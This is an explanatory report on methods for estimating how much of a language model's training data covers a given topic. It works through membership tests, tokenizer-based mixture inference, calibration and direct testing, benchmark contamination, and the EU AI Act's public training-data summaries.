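Banaei and colleagues removed the date problem by repeating the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining for the one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, with 0.135% of the tokens replaced by documents of their own. They drew these from 7,814 pairs of documents matched for source, length and difficulty, choosing one from each pair at random. The developer's released model had followed the same training order without the insertions, so it served as a control.

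Their main results cover 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model and in which the inserted document appeared only once. Inserting a document raised its average log-probability by 0.0221 per token relative to its partner, which is an increase of about 2.2% in a typical token's probability. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs, so the effect is clearly real. But documents varied so much that the effect rarely identified an individual inserted document. Even with the partner for comparison, the main test caught only 3.8% of inserted documents when it wrongly flagged 1% of the others. Dividing each score by an estimate of its noise raised this to 8.8%.

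How well the tests worked depended on which other model was available for comparison:

| Comparison model | AUROC for one document | Pairs needed to test a collection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 to 0.57 | not reported |
| Checkpoint from before the final stage | 0.60 | 87 |
| Same data in another order | 0.75 | 14 |
| The twin | 0.77 | 13 |

The last column gives the number of matched pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection. Pooling evidence across documents greatly improves detection, but only if the comparison documents closely resemble the ones being tested. Banaei and colleagues compared unrelated StackExchange posts with 13 arXiv papers that they had never inserted into the training data, and the test wrongly identified the papers as members more than 99.9% of the time.

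Papers that were never inserted gained 0.0421 per token because the model had trained on other arXiv papers. That is almost twice the 0.0232 that insertion added for arXiv papers. This spillover makes it harder to identify a particular paper in the training data, but it is more interesting for estimating coverage because it shows that training on a subject also changes the probabilities of similar documents. It can't yet be used to measure how much a model trained on a subject. ArXiv received 90% of the inserted tokens and gained the most, but the smaller domains' gains didn't follow the order of their token counts.

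Repetition has a more regular effect. For papers inserted 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 times, the gain grew almost in proportion to the number of copies. With eight copies, the test caught 79% of papers at a 1% false-flag rate, though this figure is rough because there were only about 100 pairs at each level. In principle, one could therefore estimate the number of copies from the size of the gain. When a document was inserted made little difference to its final gain, but only because two effects nearly cancelled out. Training changed the weights in larger steps early in the stage, so documents inserted then initially gained about four times as much as those inserted late. But at most about 21% of the early documents' gain remained at the end, compared with up to 82% for the late ones. Banaei and colleagues warn that the balance depends on how the step size shrinks during training, which outsiders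 usually don't know for a closed model.

These results come from one small model and one stage of training, and larger models may retain more. Post-training didn't remove the traces, since 89% of the average gain remained after the full procedure. Closed models are harder to test this way because the tests need probabilities for a text the evaluator supplies, and OpenAI's service for GPT-5-chat didn't offer what even simpler uncertainty methods needed. Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task*, likewise note that tests for closed models usually work on open ones, but that interface limits prevent tests for open models from working on closed ones. An outsider would also need a comparison model, and training one on the same data mixture requires knowing the mixture.

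### Why presence tests give poor estimates of amount

Suppose an evaluator has 10,000 documents about the parasite, of which 100 were in the training corpus. Her membership test correctly flags 10% of those 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, so it flags 10 members and 99 non-members. The total of 109 is close to the true 100 only by coincidence, since most of the flagged documents were not in the corpus. With 1,000 members, the test would flag only 190 documents, so the number of flags is a poor measure of how many of the documents were in the corpus.

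She can correct for the errors in the same way as Luo and colleagues corrected for their classifier's:

share in training = (share flagged − false-flag rate) / (detection rate − false-flag rate)

With the true error rates, this gives (1.09% − 1%) / (10% − 1%), or 1%, which is correct. If she assumes a false-flag rate of 0.5% instead of 1%, it gives (1.09% − 0.5%) / (10% − 0.5%), or 6.2%, about six times the true value. If she assumes 1.5%, the estimate is negative.

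The correction is sensitive to small errors because it divides by the difference between the detection rate and the false-flag rate. That difference was 70 percentage points in the example with code and web text, but it is only nine here. With Banaei and colleagues' detection rate of 3.8%, it would be 2.8 points, and assuming a false-flag rate of 0.5% instead of the actual 1% would turn a true share of 1% into an estimate of 16%.

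Chance adds to the uncertainty even if the evaluator knows both rates exactly. The number of flags will typically vary by about ten from one set of 10,000 documents to the next, which moves the estimate by about 1.1 percentage points. Testing more documents would reduce this variation but wouldn't correct a wrong false-flag rate. To measure that rate, she needs documents on the same topic that she knows the developer didn't use. The safest candidates are those written after the cutoff date, but using them brings back the date problem.

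Luo and colleagues tried to estimate data mixtures using membership tests. They applied 11 methods to sample documents from each domain and treated each domain's share of the flags as its share of the training data, without correcting for error rates. On OLMo-1B, the scores ranged from 29% to 48%. Assigning equal shares to the six domains would have scored 36%.

Even a perfect presence test would give an incomplete picture of coverage. It can only check documents the evaluator has, so it would miss a licensed archive or articles that another model wrote for the developer. It also doesn't count repetitions. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that the boundary of membership is unclear, because an unused document may share long stretches with one in the corpus, and a paraphrase may preserve the information without matching the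 original text. A paraphrase about the parasite should count towards coverage, whether or not a membership test would detect it.

### What the tokenizer reveals

Developers build a tokenizer from a sample of text, and the most common method, byte-pair encoding, leaves a record of which letter combinations were frequent in that sample. It starts with single bytes and merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often into one token. It then counts again and merges the next most frequent pair. Repeating this produces an ordered list of tens of thousands of merges.

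Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, use the order to estimate the mix of languages and sources. Suppose a tokenizer's text was all English or French. In English, "th" occurs 30 times per 1,000 characters and "ou" 10 times, while in French the figures are 5 and 25. (These figures are also invented.) If the list has "th" before "ou", and α is the share of English, then

30α + 5(1 − α) ≥ 10α + 25(1 − α)

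so at least half the text was English. Every merge must have been more common than every other available pair, which gives an enormous number of such limits. The sample texts used to count pairs don't exactly match the developer's, so some limits will conflict. The method then looks for the shares that violate them least.

In tests with known mixtures of 10 languages, the typical error was about 0.015 percentage points. It was about 1.3 points for five English-language sources such as books and Wikipedia, whose vocabularies are more alike than those of different languages. The method also needs suitable sample text. When Hayase and colleagues counted pairs in Wikipedia text for tokenizers built from web pages, the typical error for 10 languages rose to about 1.7 points.

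"Data Mixture Inference: What Do BPE Tokenizers Reveal about Their Training Data?" estimates that the text used to train GPT-3.5's tokenizer was 63% code and only 3% non-English text. For GPT-4o's tokenizer, the estimate is 39% non-English text, including 1.4% Hindi. A regulator who wanted a breakdown by language could use figures like these if the developer trained the tokenizer on the same mixture of text as the model.

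Developers don't always train the tokenizer on the same data as the model. Meta reported that about 82% of the training data for the first LLaMA model came from two web collections and 4.5% from books. The estimate from the tokenizer was 11% web and 23% books, so Hayase and colleagues suggest that Meta built the tokenizer from different text. Companies also reuse tokenizers. Meta copied the first 100,000 merges in Llama 3's tokenizer from GPT-3.5's, so those merges are better evidence of OpenAI's data than of Meta's.

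An evaluator needs the merge list but not access to the model. Companies sometimes publish the tokenizers of closed models so that customers can estimate costs, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o, but Anthropic stopped doing so with Claude 3. Even an exact mixture would give only the w's in the formula for expected mentions. For example, an evaluator could learn from a merge list that a corpus contains a lot of Hindi, but not how much of the Hindi text is about drug doses.

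### Predicting frequency from weights and activations

With the weights, an evaluator can examine the calculations that lead to an answer. As a model processes "Miles Davis plays the", it represents "Miles Davis" as a long list of numbers, s, and later produces another list, o, from which it predicts "trumpet". The calculation between them is complicated, but for some kinds of fact a simple linear formula comes close:

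o ≈ W × s + b

A single linear formula, with the same matrix W and vector b, maps the model's representations of most musicians to those of their instruments. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) found that such formulas work more reliably for facts whose subjects and objects often appear together in the training data. They tested this by editing the representation of a subject and checking whether the model's answer changed as the formula predicted, for example from "trumpet" to "guitar". In OLMo-7B, success rates correlated with average co-occurrence counts at 0.82. Success rates were consistently high once the average count for a relation passed about 1,000 in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in the smaller OLMo-1B.

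Merullo and colleagues then trained a statistical model to predict how often a term occurred in the corpus, using how well the linear formula worked for that term and the language model's accuracy and log-probabilities. On kinds of fact the statistical model wasn't trained on, its prediction for the object of a fact, such as "The Beatles", was within a factor of ten of the true count about 70% of the time. Predictions from accuracy and log-probabilities alone were only slightly better than always predicting the average.

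They also fitted the predictor on one language model and tested it on another trained on a different corpus. An evaluator would face this situation with an open-weight model whose training data are secret. The table shows how often the predictions were within a factor of ten.

| Basis of prediction | Object counts, GPT-J | Object counts, OLMo | Co-occurrence counts, GPT-J | Co-occurrence counts, OLMo |
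|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear structure | 65% | 49% | 76% | 68% |
| Log-probabilities | 42% | 41% | 66% | 60% |
| Always the average | 31% | 41% | 57% | 67% |

The standard deviations were mostly around 10 percentage points, so only the improvement for GPT-J's object counts is convincing. The co-occurrence results look better, but those counts are so close together that always predicting the average already does well. Merullo and colleagues also scaled the predictions by the ratio of the two models' training tokens, so the method requires an estimate of N.

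Individual estimates can be off by a factor of hundreds. Given the star Arcturus as the subject, the predictor estimated that the constellation Boötes occurred 974,550 times in GPT-J's corpus, when the true count was 2,817. For Princess Diana, it estimated 5,826 occurrences with Prince William as the subject and 131 with Prince Harry, when the true count was 27,094. If an evaluator set bin boundaries at 1,000 and 100,000 occurrences, these estimates would put Boötes in the top bin instead of the middle one, and Diana in the middle or bottom bin depending on which son the question mentioned.

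Two 2026 papers try to recover the data mixture from a model's weights. *WARP* does this for fine-tuned models by merging models to approximate the missing steps of training. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* trains a neural network on the weights of many small language models (90,000 to 150,000 parameters each) with known mixtures of Shakespeare, children's stories and Wikipedia, then uses it to estimate the mixture for new models. Doing the same for a leading model would require training many comparable models on known mixtures, which no outside evaluator could afford. For closed models, the developer would also have to give the evaluator access to the weights, which commercial interfaces that return only text don't provide.

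## Can testing the model directly replace knowledge of its training data?

To judge how far to trust a model on a rare parasite, an evaluator could ignore the training data, ask the model questions about the parasite and mark the answers. The availability of such tests is the most serious objection to coverage-based estimates, because users care whether answers are right and coverage is only an indirect sign of that. A test also reflects factors that a passage count omits, such as post-training, retrieval and the model's ability to reason, and it works on any closed model that takes questions.

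### What 100 questions can show

Suppose experts write and check 100 questions about the parasite, and the model gets 80 right. A different 100 questions would have given a slightly different score, so the evaluator needs a range. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for this, is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of right answers, n is the number of questions, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The resulting interval is 71% to 87%, which rules out 50%, the accuracy of the middle bin. An outsider couldn't rule that out from coverage without knowing the data mixture.

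*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one over the usual textbook formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The textbook formula would give 72% to 88% for the parasite, so the choice hardly matters there, but it matters more in small tests. If a model gets 20 out of 20 right, the textbook interval is 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval is 84% to 100%.

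Both formulas assume that the questions are independent. If the evaluator asks ten questions about each of ten articles, a model that gets one question about an article wrong is more likely to get others about it wrong too. With a correlation of 0.2 between answers about the same article, the 100 questions give about as much information as 36 independent ones, and the interval widens to 64–90%.

### Signals that vary from answer to answer

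A test score is an average, so it gives every answer about the parasite the same 80% chance of being correct. To find the answers most likely to be wrong, the evaluator needs a signal that varies from answer to answer, and several such signals don't require a corpus.

Log-probability is the traditional signal, but it works only moderately well, at least on older models. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*, a 2026 paper, reports an average AUROC of 0.64 for the probability of LLaMA2-70B's answers and 0.67 for the entropy of its predictions. A smaller model trained to imitate LLaMA2-70B gave a better signal, at 0.72.

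The evaluator can also ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. Suppose she asks ten times where Dante was born and gets "Florence" four times, "Florence, Italy" three times, "Ravenna" twice and "Rome" once. Only four answers match exactly, but seven name the same city. Semantic entropy deals with this by grouping answers by meaning before measuring how spread out they are:

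H = −Σ p(c) × log p(c)

In this formula, p(c) is the share of answers with meaning c. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 1.28 if each wording counts separately and 0.80 if the two versions of Florence count as one. It is zero when all ten answers mean the same thing. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) traces the grouping idea to Kuhn and colleagues (2023). It calls the idea a starting point for long free-form answers, for which researchers still have no agreed definition of confidence or correctness.

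Asking ten times also costs about ten times as much as asking once. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that for agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, the cost grows with both the number of samples and the number of steps.

The cheapest signal is stated confidence. The evaluator asks the model to give a number from 0 to 100 with its answer.

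### How well models judge their own answers

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions that were written for the benchmark and kept private. It uses the Brier score, the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Someone who guessed among four options and always stated 25% confidence would expect a score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 0.367.

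The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so each result should be compared with the score for the same accuracy at constant confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% of the questions right. Stating 82.7% confidence every time would have given it a worse score, 0.143, so the variation in its confidence carried information. A human volunteer got 70.5% right and scored 0.105, a much larger improvement over the 0.208 for a constant 70.5%. The volunteer had internet access and a minute per question, and so could sometimes check an answer. The questions were also unusual. Some asked for a particular word in a well-known book, and others for facts nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a Madrid kiosk on a certain day. A good score on these questions doesn't establish that a model's confidence would be lower when its answers about parasites are wrong.

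Other results for recent models are less encouraging. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of 90 or more for 123 of its answers in one condition. Its average confidence in those answers was 98.5, but only 83% of them were right. The wrong answers, about 21 in all, had nearly the same confidence as the right ones, so no confidence cut-off would have separated them well. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in that condition and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

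In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. Its average predicted success rate was 61.7%, and its actual success rate was 10.3%. Choosing problems by the model's own estimates favours those whose chances it has overestimated, so the gap would probably be smaller if the conjectures were chosen another way. Forecasting success on a research problem is also different from judging an answer already given.

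Calibration can also vary by subject. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial models in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* and found that their use of uncertain language depended heavily on the domain and the conversation. Calibration errors, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, reached 44%. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a model calibrated on history is also calibrated on parasitology, and needs verified answers about parasites to find out.

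### Post-training and commercial interfaces

Pretrained models are fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but post-training makes them less so even as their accuracy improves, according to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense. One likely reason is that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so developers who train for high scores reward guessing. Post-training may worsen the calibration of log-probability more than that of stated confidence, which is sometimes the better calibrated of the two afterward. The two researchers found no calibration results in public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and OLMo 3.

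Tests that need log-probabilities can't be run through many commercial interfaces, which no longer provide them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that only 164 of 710 working endpoints (23%) returned log-probabilities on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Claude models have never returned them and that Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

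OpenAI's support for log-probabilities is less clear. Hsiao obtained them from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but users in the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quote an error message that says reasoning models don't support them. OpenAI's reference page for programmers, *Create chat completion*, warns that the available settings differ between models, particularly newer reasoning models. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) lists interfaces from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek whose documentation includes log-probabilities, but an evaluator still has to check whether a particular model returns them.

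Repeated samples and stated confidence need only the model's text output, so they remain available. Better prompts can make stated confidence more accurate. Hsiao asked models to judge the quality of other texts, warned them that they had been overconfident before, and had them argue both sides before deciding. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this cut the calibration error on one set of tasks from 8.9% to 3.8%. But the models were given the texts they judged, and the same prompt may help less when a model has to recall a fact.

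An outside program can also score the answers. Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Pinocchio*, trained one on answers from seven models. It reached an AUROC of 0.862 on new answers from those models and worked to some extent on 13 others. The score is far better than Zhang and colleagues got by counting phrases in questions, although the studies used different questions and models. But someone had to mark the answers used to train the program, and its own training data may contain little about the parasite.

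### Where direct testing falls short

Test questions with checked answers are scarce for the subjects where people most need an estimate. Bowyer and colleagues cite CUAD, a test of contract reading with 510 labelled documents. Making it required law students and experienced attorneys and cost an estimated $2 million, or nearly $4,000 per document. Only a handful of people may be able to write questions about an obscure parasite, and experts may not yet know the answers to questions about a disease that appeared last month.

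Confident errors are a different problem because they make the model's own signals misleading. A model that has learned a popular myth can give it a high probability, repeat it in all ten samples and state 95% confidence. Users can't rely on the model's tone to reveal the error either. Ulmer and colleagues cite a March 2025 test by the *Columbia Journalism Review* in which ChatGPT misidentified news articles 67% of the time but hedged in only 7.5% of its replies.

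Coverage doesn't help detect myths, because they also have high counts in the training data. It can help detect answers the model makes up, since a co-occurrence count of zero can flag a wrong answer even when the model repeats it in every sample. Adding counts to log-probability helped little in Zhang and colleagues' tests, perhaps because such cases are too rare to change the averages much.

A test score also depends on the mix of questions. Suppose 90 of the 100 parasite questions are about common symptoms, which the model answers with 80% accuracy, and ten are about drug resistance, which it answers with 20% accuracy. The model will score about 74%. If doctors ask about the two subjects equally often, its accuracy for them will be 50%. Corpus counts for each subject could have suggested that drug resistance needed more questions. The evaluator could also correct the mix without a corpus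 by drawing her questions from the ones doctors actually ask, if she can get them.

### When the test is in the training data

Contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training corpus, makes scores too high. If a model would normally get 60% right but has memorised the answers to 30 of 100 questions, it will score about 72%. The Wilson interval for that score is 63% to 80%, which excludes the true 60% because it accounts only for chance.

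Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues (2023) argued in *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* that nobody outside the developer could certify that a closed model hadn't seen a public test, and they proposed assuming contamination wherever it was possible. They noted that OpenAI had found one large benchmark, BIG-Bench, too compromised to use.

Researchers can also leak a test by running it. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024) examined 212 papers that evaluated GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. In 90 of them, about 42%, the researchers used ChatGPT's website, whose terms allowed OpenAI to train on what users typed. Balloccu and colleagues estimated that these papers exposed about 4.7 million examples from 263 benchmarks. The figure may be too high, because they assumed that a paper used a whole dataset unless it mentioned taking a sample. It also counts every example OpenAI could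 have trained on, whether or not it did.

Outsiders can search a model's training data directly when the corpus is open. In *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, Gorla and Puduppully (February 2026) examined Tabula-8B, a model that makes predictions from tables written out as text. It had scored 99.6% on a test about women's employment. They searched its open training corpus and found all 753 rows of that test, including the answers. Eight of the model's ten best results were on contaminated datasets.

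One of the eight tasks, predicting the day of the week on which someone did a Peloton workout, would have passed an ordinary check because Gorla and Puduppully found none of the workout records they searched for in the corpus. But when they searched for one of the dates, 30 November 2021, together with "Tuesday", they found 844 matches in unrelated tables. Those matches are a leak if the goal is to test calendar arithmetic, but they are good coverage for a user who only wants to know what day it was.

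Gorla and Puduppully also compared Tabula-8B with a model trained from the same starting point on general instructions and examples of the answer format. On 12 stock and financial datasets, whose data are widely copied online, Tabula-8B beat always giving the most common answer by 66 percentage points, and the other model beat it by 48. On 14 other datasets, both beat it by about 7. Memorisation would explain this pattern, although Tabula-8B may also have become better at reading price tables by training on so many of them. Gorla and Puduppully searched only for certain patterns in the best-scoring datasets, so they could prove that some test data were in the training data but could not rule this out for any dataset.

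With a closed model, a suspicious score may stay unexplained. In May 2026, Seminara, Furnari and Torresani (2026), in *RECIPE*, tested models on predicting the next steps of practical tasks, such as cooking a dish. They used four public datasets to train their own models and held back three others. An open model they started from, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 39.2% on the first group and 32.5% on the second. Two commercial models showed the reverse:

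| Model | Four datasets used for training | Three held-back datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before their training | 39.2% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after their training | 46.6% | 46.1% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 55.5% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56.3% | 69.7% |

The held-back datasets are smaller and publicly available, so the commercial models may have trained on them. The datasets may also simply suit larger models better. Seminara and colleagues wrote that the scores were consistent with contamination but that they couldn't verify it from outside. The membership tests available to outsiders are too weak to determine whether a model trained on a particular dataset. A developer with an index of its corpus could search for the test examples in an afternoon.

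### New questions and private questions

The simplest remedy is to write the questions after the developer has finished training the model, so the model can't have memorised them. Jacovi and colleagues point out that this guarantee doesn't extend to the next model, so evaluators have to keep paying for new tests. To measure what a model learned about the parasite, the evaluator needs new questions about facts that were already in print when the model was trained. A question about last week's election would test something the model had no chance to learn, unless it can search the web.

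Private tests stay useful for longer, but running one on a closed model sends the questions to its developer. ffrench-Constant and colleagues submitted their 200 private questions through commercial interfaces about 9,000 times in total. Under Jacovi and colleagues' strict rule, the questions remain safe only if every company involved promises not to train on them. Some companies do, including OpenAI, which has excluded data sent through its programming interface from training by default since March 2023, but outsiders have to take such promises on trust.

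Hiding only the answers gives less protection, because a developer could collect the questions without realising they came from a test and pay someone to answer them. Private tests are also expensive to maintain and often small, and other researchers cannot check them for mistakes.

### When coverage adds information

Knowing a topic's coverage improves the accuracy estimate most when the evaluator has few test questions. Suppose the parasite has 700 passages, which puts it in the bin with 20% accuracy, and accuracy varies by about 12 percentage points between topics in that bin. In a standard Bayesian calculation, knowing the bin counts as much as about ten test questions with two correct answers. In each test in the table, the model gets 40% of the questions right. The estimates without coverage start by assuming that every accuracy from 0% to 100% is equally likely, as in the Bayesian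 interval that Bowyer and colleagues recommend.

| Test questions | Right answers | Estimate without coverage | Estimate with coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 50% | 20% |
| 5 | 2 | 43% | 27% |
| 20 | 8 | 41% | 33% |
| 100 | 40 | 40% | 38% |

Without test questions, the evaluator can estimate the model's accuracy on the topic only from coverage. If the evaluator has 100 test questions, adding coverage changes the estimate by two percentage points, and if the true accuracy is 40%, it moves the estimate in the wrong direction. Counts from a proxy corpus should get even less weight, because they may put the topic in the wrong coverage bin.

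Knowing the training data's coverage of a subject adds almost nothing to an estimate of average accuracy when the evaluator has several hundred new, independent questions that resemble what users ask, or when the model reads the answer in a document or works it out by a rule it has mastered. Coverage is still useful for checking the test. If a model scores 95% on a public test about a parasite with only 700 training passages, the questions may be easy, or the model may have found the answers in a well-written source, but the evaluator has good reason to write 20 new questions before believing the score.

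## What do published training data summaries reveal about coverage?

A count of the training passages on a topic helps an evaluator most when she has few test questions, but only the developer can supply that count. The EU's AI Act and California's AB 2013 now require developers to publish summaries of their training data. Neither law requires topic counts, and what the leading developers have published isn't enough to estimate them.

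### What the EU template requires

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, even under an open-source licence, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form that providers must fill in. The form covers every stage from pretraining to post-training, but not documents that the model only retrieves while answering.

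| Part of the training data | What the company must disclose | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| All text | One of three sizes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion | The number of tokens |
| Public datasets | The name of any dataset above 3% of the text from public datasets, and a general description of the rest | The size of each |
| Pages it crawled itself | The top 10% of domain names by amount of content, plus crawler names, dates and kinds of site | The amount from each domain |
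| Licensed data | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video | Suppliers, subjects and amounts |
| Other private datasets | Names that are already public, and a general description of the rest | Amounts |
| User data | The products it came from | Amounts |
| Synthetic data | The models that generated it | Subjects and amounts |

Images, audio and video have three separate size bands. The bands are so wide that two models in the middle band for text could differ by a factor of 10,000 in the amount of text they were trained on. The Commission also states in the notice that the template doesn't require the "exact mix and composition of data sources". A summary that gives only what the template requires therefore won't provide w_s, the source shares in the formula for expected mentions, E(t) = N × Σ w_s × r_s(t).

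Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* says the organisation proposed precise figures for the size and composition of datasets, but the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these rules, settled for broad ranges. The Commission defends the template as a balance between transparency and trade secrets.

Legislators wrote the summary requirement mainly for rights holders. A novelist, for example, wants to know whether a developer used her books, but estimating coverage requires knowing how much text on a topic the developer used. This difference matters most for licensed data. The Commission asks for little detail about it because the rights holders signed the contracts and already know what they licensed. Other readers therefore learn least about licensed data, which is also the material they are least likely to find on the open web.

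Some of the purposes listed in the notice relate more closely to coverage. Companies that build on a model should be able to judge how diverse its data are, and researchers should be able to study its limitations. But the Commission required specific details only where people need them to exercise their legal rights, and probably no legal right depends on how many passages the data contain about a topic such as a parasite.

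The list of crawled domains may be the most useful field. An evaluator could visit the listed sites and count how often they mention the parasite, which would give her some of the mention rates. She still wouldn't know how much text came from each site, and a small specialist site might fall outside the top 10%. The list also isn't meant to include pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, because the form treats Common Crawl as a public dataset.

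Companies also appear to disagree about what the field requires. MLex reported uncertainty about its scope in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*. The notice may have contributed to this, since it describes the field as a narrative summary, while the form itself calls for a list of names such as "example.com".

### GPT-6 Astra's summary, field by field

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September, the day before the model reached the EU market. OpenAI ticked the highest size band for text, images, audio and video.

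For text, this puts the total above 10 trillion tokens, which isn't quite N, the number of training tokens. The size requested on the form is the one after filtering and before training, so a company probably doesn't have to count text again for each training pass. The company may also leave out datasets that keep changing. OpenAI used audio and video partly as transcripts and captions, and doesn't specify whether these count towards the text total.

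OpenAI names only one dataset, Common Crawl. Its maintainers release the archive in dated snapshots, and OpenAI doesn't identify which ones it used. If OpenAI followed the instructions, no other public dataset made up more than 3% of the text from public datasets. That limit applies only to shares within this category, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how large the category is.

The form has two boxes for licensed data, yes and no. OpenAI added a third, "Other", and ticked it, explaining that its partnerships may include access to archives that aren't public. A reader can infer that an archive like the specialist one in the parasite example might exist, but not who owns it or what it covers. OpenAI also obtained private datasets from other third parties and says they cover a diverse set of domains.

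OpenAI lists types of site rather than names in the field for crawled domain names, including research and patent repositories, government resources, document-sharing services and community sites. An evaluator can't count mentions of the parasite in "academic repositories" without knowing which ones were crawled, and these may or may not include a large archive of parasitology papers.

The synthetic data make coverage of rare topics even harder to estimate. OpenAI generated some with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and some with specialised models, partly to fill gaps in domains and languages where specialised data are scarce. A topic that is rare on the web may therefore have extra training material that outsiders can't see. If OpenAI had a model write 50,000 passages about the parasite, a count based on web text would be far too low. Outsiders also can't see the examples of real office work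 that experienced professionals wrote for OpenAI and its vendors.

OpenAI describes the languages in its training data as "multilingual, with strong English coverage and substantial representation" of the EU's official languages. A hospital in Malta can learn from this that the corpus includes some Maltese, but not whether it makes up a thousandth of the text or a millionth. The dates are more useful. OpenAI gives May 2026 as the approximate end of its crawl and 6 August 2026 as the latest date for some of the data, so a disease first described in September 2026 would have no coverage in the original release.

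| Term in the formula | What the summary establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| N | More than 10 trillion text tokens, probably without repetitions | An upper limit, and the number of passes |
| The sources s | Common Crawl and several broad kinds of source | Names for nearly everything else |
| w_s | Nothing | All the shares |
| r_s(t), the mention rates | Outsiders could estimate them for Common Crawl | The snapshots, the filters and every private source |

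Suppose an outsider knew both sources and both mention rates from the earlier parasite example. If N is 10 trillion, the parasite's mention count passes 100,000 when the archive supplies 0.90% of the tokens. If N is 50 trillion, it passes 100,000 at 0.10%. OpenAI's answers are compatible with both totals and with any share, so the parasite could be in the evaluator's middle bin or her top one. The summary would rule out the bottom bin, but only because the example supplies the mention rates.

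### Apertus and the Accountability Lab's grades

The Swiss AI Initiative's summary for Apertus, a family of fully open models, uses the same form. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (GPAI means general-purpose AI), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) report that the Apertus team filled in every field and marked those that didn't apply. The form has no field for topic counts, but readers can download the training data and index it to count topics themselves. The summary is useful for estimating coverage mainly because it leads readers to the data. Even a perfect list of a closed model's sources would include some archives that readers can't open.

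The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin grades summaries from F to A+ with a method that Blankvoort and colleagues developed. They divided the form into 242 checks, each worth zero, half or full marks, and gave the more important checks more weight. The checks measure transparency (clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness) and usefulness (accessibility and comprehension). The evaluators average the results within each of eight parts of the summary, then average the parts. Optional fields count too, so a company that discloses only the minimum loses marks. In the first round, one person scored each summary and another checked the scores.

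These are some of the grades in AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* in early December 2026:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | NVIDIA | B | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | C | C |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
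| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

A summary can get a good grade even if nobody can use it to estimate coverage. Bria AI trained its Bria 3.2 model only on licensed data, and the template asks very little about such data. The company's summary still scored 87% for transparency and 95% for usefulness in the first round because it answered the questions properly, but outsiders can't count anything in the data. The grades measure how well a company filled in the form, and outsiders can't check most of the answers against the training data.

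A company can also get a C+ without disclosing more than half of what an evaluator needs. Only detailed answers help in estimating coverage, but the eight parts of the grade have equal weight, and one of them concerns the document itself, such as its structure and how easy it is to find. The summary for GPT-5.6 Luna, another OpenAI model, scored 68% for transparency and 48% for usefulness. According to AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.6 Luna*, it matched the template's structure and lost points mostly for general answers where the form encourages detail.

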